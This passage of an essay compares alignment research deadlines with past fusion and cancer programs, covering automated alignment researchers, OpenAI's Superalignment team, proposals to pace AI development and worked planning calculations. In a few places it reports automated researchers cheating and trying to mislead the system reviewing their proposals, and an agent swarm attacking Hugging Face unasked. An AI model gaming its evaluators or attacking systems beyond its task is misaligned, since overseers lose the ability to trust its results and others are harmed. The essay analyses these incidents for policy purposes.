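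Some of this already shows in Chen's results. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, which also dominated the published research. The team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI researcher reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the reported results came from cheating. Chen and his coauthors warn that their AI researchers were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

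AI labor could also help with the checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI work, such as tools for detecting a model that hides its intentions. This seems like the best use of them, because researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether a tool finds it. But a tool that finds every planted flaw may still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

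The same AI labor can also speed up capabilities research, which sets the deadline. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that its models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. Suppose AGI and a solution to alignment are both eight years away. If AI labor makes capabilities research four times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast, AGI arrives in two years and the solution in four, so the solution is two years late even though alignment research has sped up. Chen and his coauthors think such a gap is a real risk, because it is easier to get feedback on whether a model has become more capable than on whether it has become safer.

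## What do the two cases warn about planning alignment to a deadline?

OpenAI set the best-known alignment deadline on July 5, 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it with large amounts of computing power to do much of the remaining work.

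OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made and "probably more than humanity has spent on alignment research in total so far", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The announcement was more careful than most of the famous forecasts about fusion and cancer. OpenAI conceded that it might not succeed, and it explained in a footnote that success would require convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that the team had solved the problem. That standard is harder to check than a death rate, but it at least kept OpenAI from being the only judge.

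The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. A few days later, Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it had promised.

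The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the announcement did not specify whether the team would get that amount every year or in total. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, even getting that amount every year would give the team only 2 percent of the new total.

The original goal is still unmet. The plan to automate alignment research continued after the team ended, but in September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build better AI systems without people.

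### The March 2028 target

OpenAI set two more dates in an October 2025 livestream. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, specified March 2028.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first date by its own measurements and was keeping the second. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November 2026 *Research acceleration* update estimated that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks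 without help, up from 13 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing one kind of infrastructure code. These figures are consistent with the announcement, because the definition of an intern allows for human direction, but OpenAI both wrote that definition and judged whether it had been met.

OpenAI's March 2028 target is for capabilities, although the company hopes the automated researcher will also work on alignment. OpenAI says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", so the date seems to be a deadline for alignment researchers rather than a plan for meeting it.

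Anthropic has a narrower alignment goal. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Researchers can check whether a tool finds problems they planted, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it finds most of the others, because nobody knows how many there are.

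### Who sets the date

Planners and campaigners for fusion and cancer research chose the deadlines of 1976, 1998 and 2015 for their own reasons, and they could set new ones when those years passed. No rival technology forced a deadline on either field. Delaying a reactor costs money, and people die waiting for a cure, but either would still be useful if it arrived in 2050.

An alignment deadline depends on how fast AI progresses. A planner who expects to miss it can try to speed up the research, delay the AI systems, or accept weaker assurance that they are safe. Fusion planners did not have the third option, because no one can run a power station on a plasma that falls short of the required gain. An AI company, however, can deploy a poorly understood model, and the model may work well for months. If nobody chooses among the three options, the company will end up with weaker assurance.

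OpenAI has recently tried to speed up the research. Its safety and alignment staff put in 77 percent more documented workweeks in September 2026 than in January, according to the November update. The increase came from new hires and from researchers who changed topics. It accelerated after July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to.

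### Calls for delay

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signers at the start, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and both former leaders of Superalignment.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Reece (2026) quotes their argument that society may need "the option to buy time". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. One reason to involve governments is that a company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows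 for safety slowdown* (2026) describes.

Six weeks later, some of the signers went further. Pachocki called for an industry slowdown on the same day that OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organization (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Amodei (2026) then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

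Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time. Studying alignment on that year's models, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers well enough to be worth studying. His case for delay therefore depends on researchers now being able to learn what they need from existing models.

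President Trump rejected slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both responses are more about who would fall behind than whether the extra time would help.

Others think Amodei asks for far too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) was written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on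 November 30, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The delays proposed so far are much shorter than a year. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. In Lifland's forecasting model, the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the shorter one would delay it by about two weeks if the company keeps it up throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Anthropic fairly calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, but two weeks is no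 substitute for the year or two Amodei wanted.

Delaying one model may also do little to slow a company's research. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analyzed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

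### A milestone instead of a date

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed tying the pace of AI to progress in safety research. He suggested log-perplexity as the measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models have scored below 0.8. Pachocki expects surprising new abilities at around 0.7.

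He wants companies to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behavior. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. He did not specify where the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

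In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes error per token hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one company splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500. If the first model's error is 0.8 per token, the second's is 0.53, because the same total error is spread over more tokens. Companies could fix this by measuring error per character instead.

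An advantage of this approach over a dated plan is that nobody has to guess when alignment research will finish. If it takes longer than expected, the companies wait. NCI's cancer virus program had no such test. But companies under pressure may soften the milestone when they reach the limit, as von Eschenbach softened his 2015 goal for cancer.

Companies also have to trust each other to wait. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether others were applying comparable standards.

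### What went wrong with earlier dates

People still quote the 1976 fusion plan's dates without the budgets that came with them. They could easily make the same mistake with Superalignment. If July 2027 passes without a solution, some people will conclude that alignment can't be hurried, although the team lost its leaders in the first year and reportedly never got the computing power it was promised. OpenAI could have prevented some of this confusion by publishing each year how much of that computing power it had delivered, and by withdrawing the date when it broke up the team. American fusion managers were open in this way with federal auditors about the 1976 plan's dates.

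People can also easily mistake a milestone for the goal. When the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition in December 2022, much of the news coverage suggested that fusion power was close, although much of what a power plant needs was still missing. An automated AI researcher could be a similar milestone for alignment. OpenAI might meet its March 2028 date and still have no reliable way to check the alignment research the system produced. Before announcing a milestone, planners should write down what will still be missing when they reach it.

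A shortage of money or time tends to push a program toward its leading method, as it did when the Department of Energy gave up the MFTF-B mirror machine and kept the tokamak. Concentration can be the right choice, but it depends on the numbers. Suppose an alignment program's favorite method has a 50 percent chance of working with the whole budget and 40 percent with half. If a second method has a 20 percent chance with the other half, and the two fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

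1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52 percent

Splitting the effort between two methods is slightly better than putting all of it into the favorite. But if the second method can work only when the first does, the split program has just a 40 percent chance of success. The search for an HIV vaccine showed that fifty variations on one idea offer little protection if the idea is wrong. OpenAI's 2023 and 2026 plans both rely heavily on automated researchers, so an alternative would be most valuable if it did not depend on them.

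A sponsor may also lose patience after a missed date. When Congress cut the fusion budget in 1996 and 1997, the program had already missed its 1990 deadline for an engineering device. Tight federal budgets probably explain more of the cut, but the missed deadline can't have helped the program's case. The fusion cuts meant a later reactor, but an alignment sponsor who gave up after a missed date would withdraw money just as the dangerous systems arrived. Two protections are a minimum budget that doesn't depend on meeting the date and a public review scheduled in advance, like the one the American Cancer Society held after meeting about half of its goal for 2015.

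Research can also become useful too late for the person who funded it, as the cancer virus program did when it helped AIDS researchers. A planner with a deadline has to give less weight to such late benefits. If an alignment project has a 30 percent chance of an important discovery, and one such discovery in ten becomes usable within four years, the project has a 3 percent chance of helping in time.

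But the planner doesn't know that the deadline is four years away. AI progress may slow, or governments may agree to delay it, and then the slower research will matter. A sponsor who cancels all of that research is relying heavily on one forecast of AI progress.

### More money or more time?

A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how the choice between money and delay depends on what is holding alignment back. Suppose advanced AI is four years away, and a planner thinks alignment is equally likely to be either of two kinds of problem. If it is tractable, researchers already know roughly what to try, and the median time to a solution is three years. If important knowledge is missing, the median is 20 years.

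Assume too that the waiting time is exponential, so the chance of a solution in the next year is the same however long people have been looking. With a median wait of m years, the chance of a solution within T years is

1 − 2^(−T/m)

With four years available, that gives 60 percent if the problem is tractable and 13 percent if knowledge is missing, for an average of 37 percent.

Suppose extra money cuts the medians to 1.5 and 18 years. The money helps a lot with the tractable problem because researchers know what to buy with it. Alternatively, governments could delay advanced AI by two years without changing the research budget.

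| Plan | If tractable | If knowledge is missing | Overall, at even odds | Overall, at 80% odds that knowledge is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 13% | 37% | 22% |
| More money | 84% | 14% | 49% | 28% |
| Two more years | 75% | 19% | 47% | 30% |
| Both | 94% | 21% | 57% | 35% |

Money is slightly better than time if there is a 50 percent chance that knowledge is missing, and slightly worse if the chance is 80 percent. The order switches at about 67 percent. Having both is clearly best in either case, so a planner who can get both should not spend long comparing them.

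The planner should also revise the odds with experience. If four years passed without a solution, the probability that knowledge was missing would rise from 50 to 69 percent. If AI progress had been slower than expected and another four years remained, delay would then be a slightly better choice.

Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland may be about whether alignment is tractable or depends on missing knowledge. Two extra years raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points if alignment is tractable, but by only 6 if knowledge is missing, where even ten extra years would leave it below 40 percent. If the two cases are equally likely, a two-month delay, like the one Lifland's model predicts from a 60-to-90-day wait, adds about one point.

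The example leaves out serial work, and including it would make money less useful. Suppose both kinds of problem begin with two years of steps that nobody can shorten, leaving only two of the four years for the search. At even odds, more money then gives a 34 percent chance of success, and two more years give 37 percent.

It also assumes that delay does no harm and that people will recognize a solution when they have one. Delay would postpone new medicines and other benefits of AI, and rival countries might not join in. If researchers can't tell a real solution from a convincing mistake, all the percentages are too high.

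### The danger of assuming that nothing can be hurried

A planner who concludes from fusion and cancer that money is wasted until the missing knowledge arrives can make that belief come true. A sponsor who thinks a field isn't ready gives it little money, the field moves slowly, and the slow progress seems to prove the sponsor right. After 1996, American fusion had a much smaller budget and no target date for a demonstration plant, so its slow progress in those years shows very little about what a larger program could have done.

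The hepatitis B vaccine is a counterexample from cancer research. If sponsors had insisted, as David Baltimore did, on first understanding how the virus causes cancer, many more people would have died of liver cancer.

In the invented example, withholding the extra money seems to be the worse mistake. If alignment is tractable and the sponsor withholds the money, the chance of success is 24 points lower than if the sponsor had spent it. If knowledge is missing and the sponsor spends the money anyway, the chance still rises by about one point, and the main loss is the money. A sponsor with a better use for the money might still withhold it, but would need to be quite confident that knowledge was missing.

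Amodei's view that researchers could have done little with extra time in 2023 deserves some of the same suspicion. In 2017 he, Leike and several colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people pick the better clip from pairs of short videos. The robot was far simpler than any model that now worries them, but five years later OpenAI used a later version of that method to train ChatGPT.
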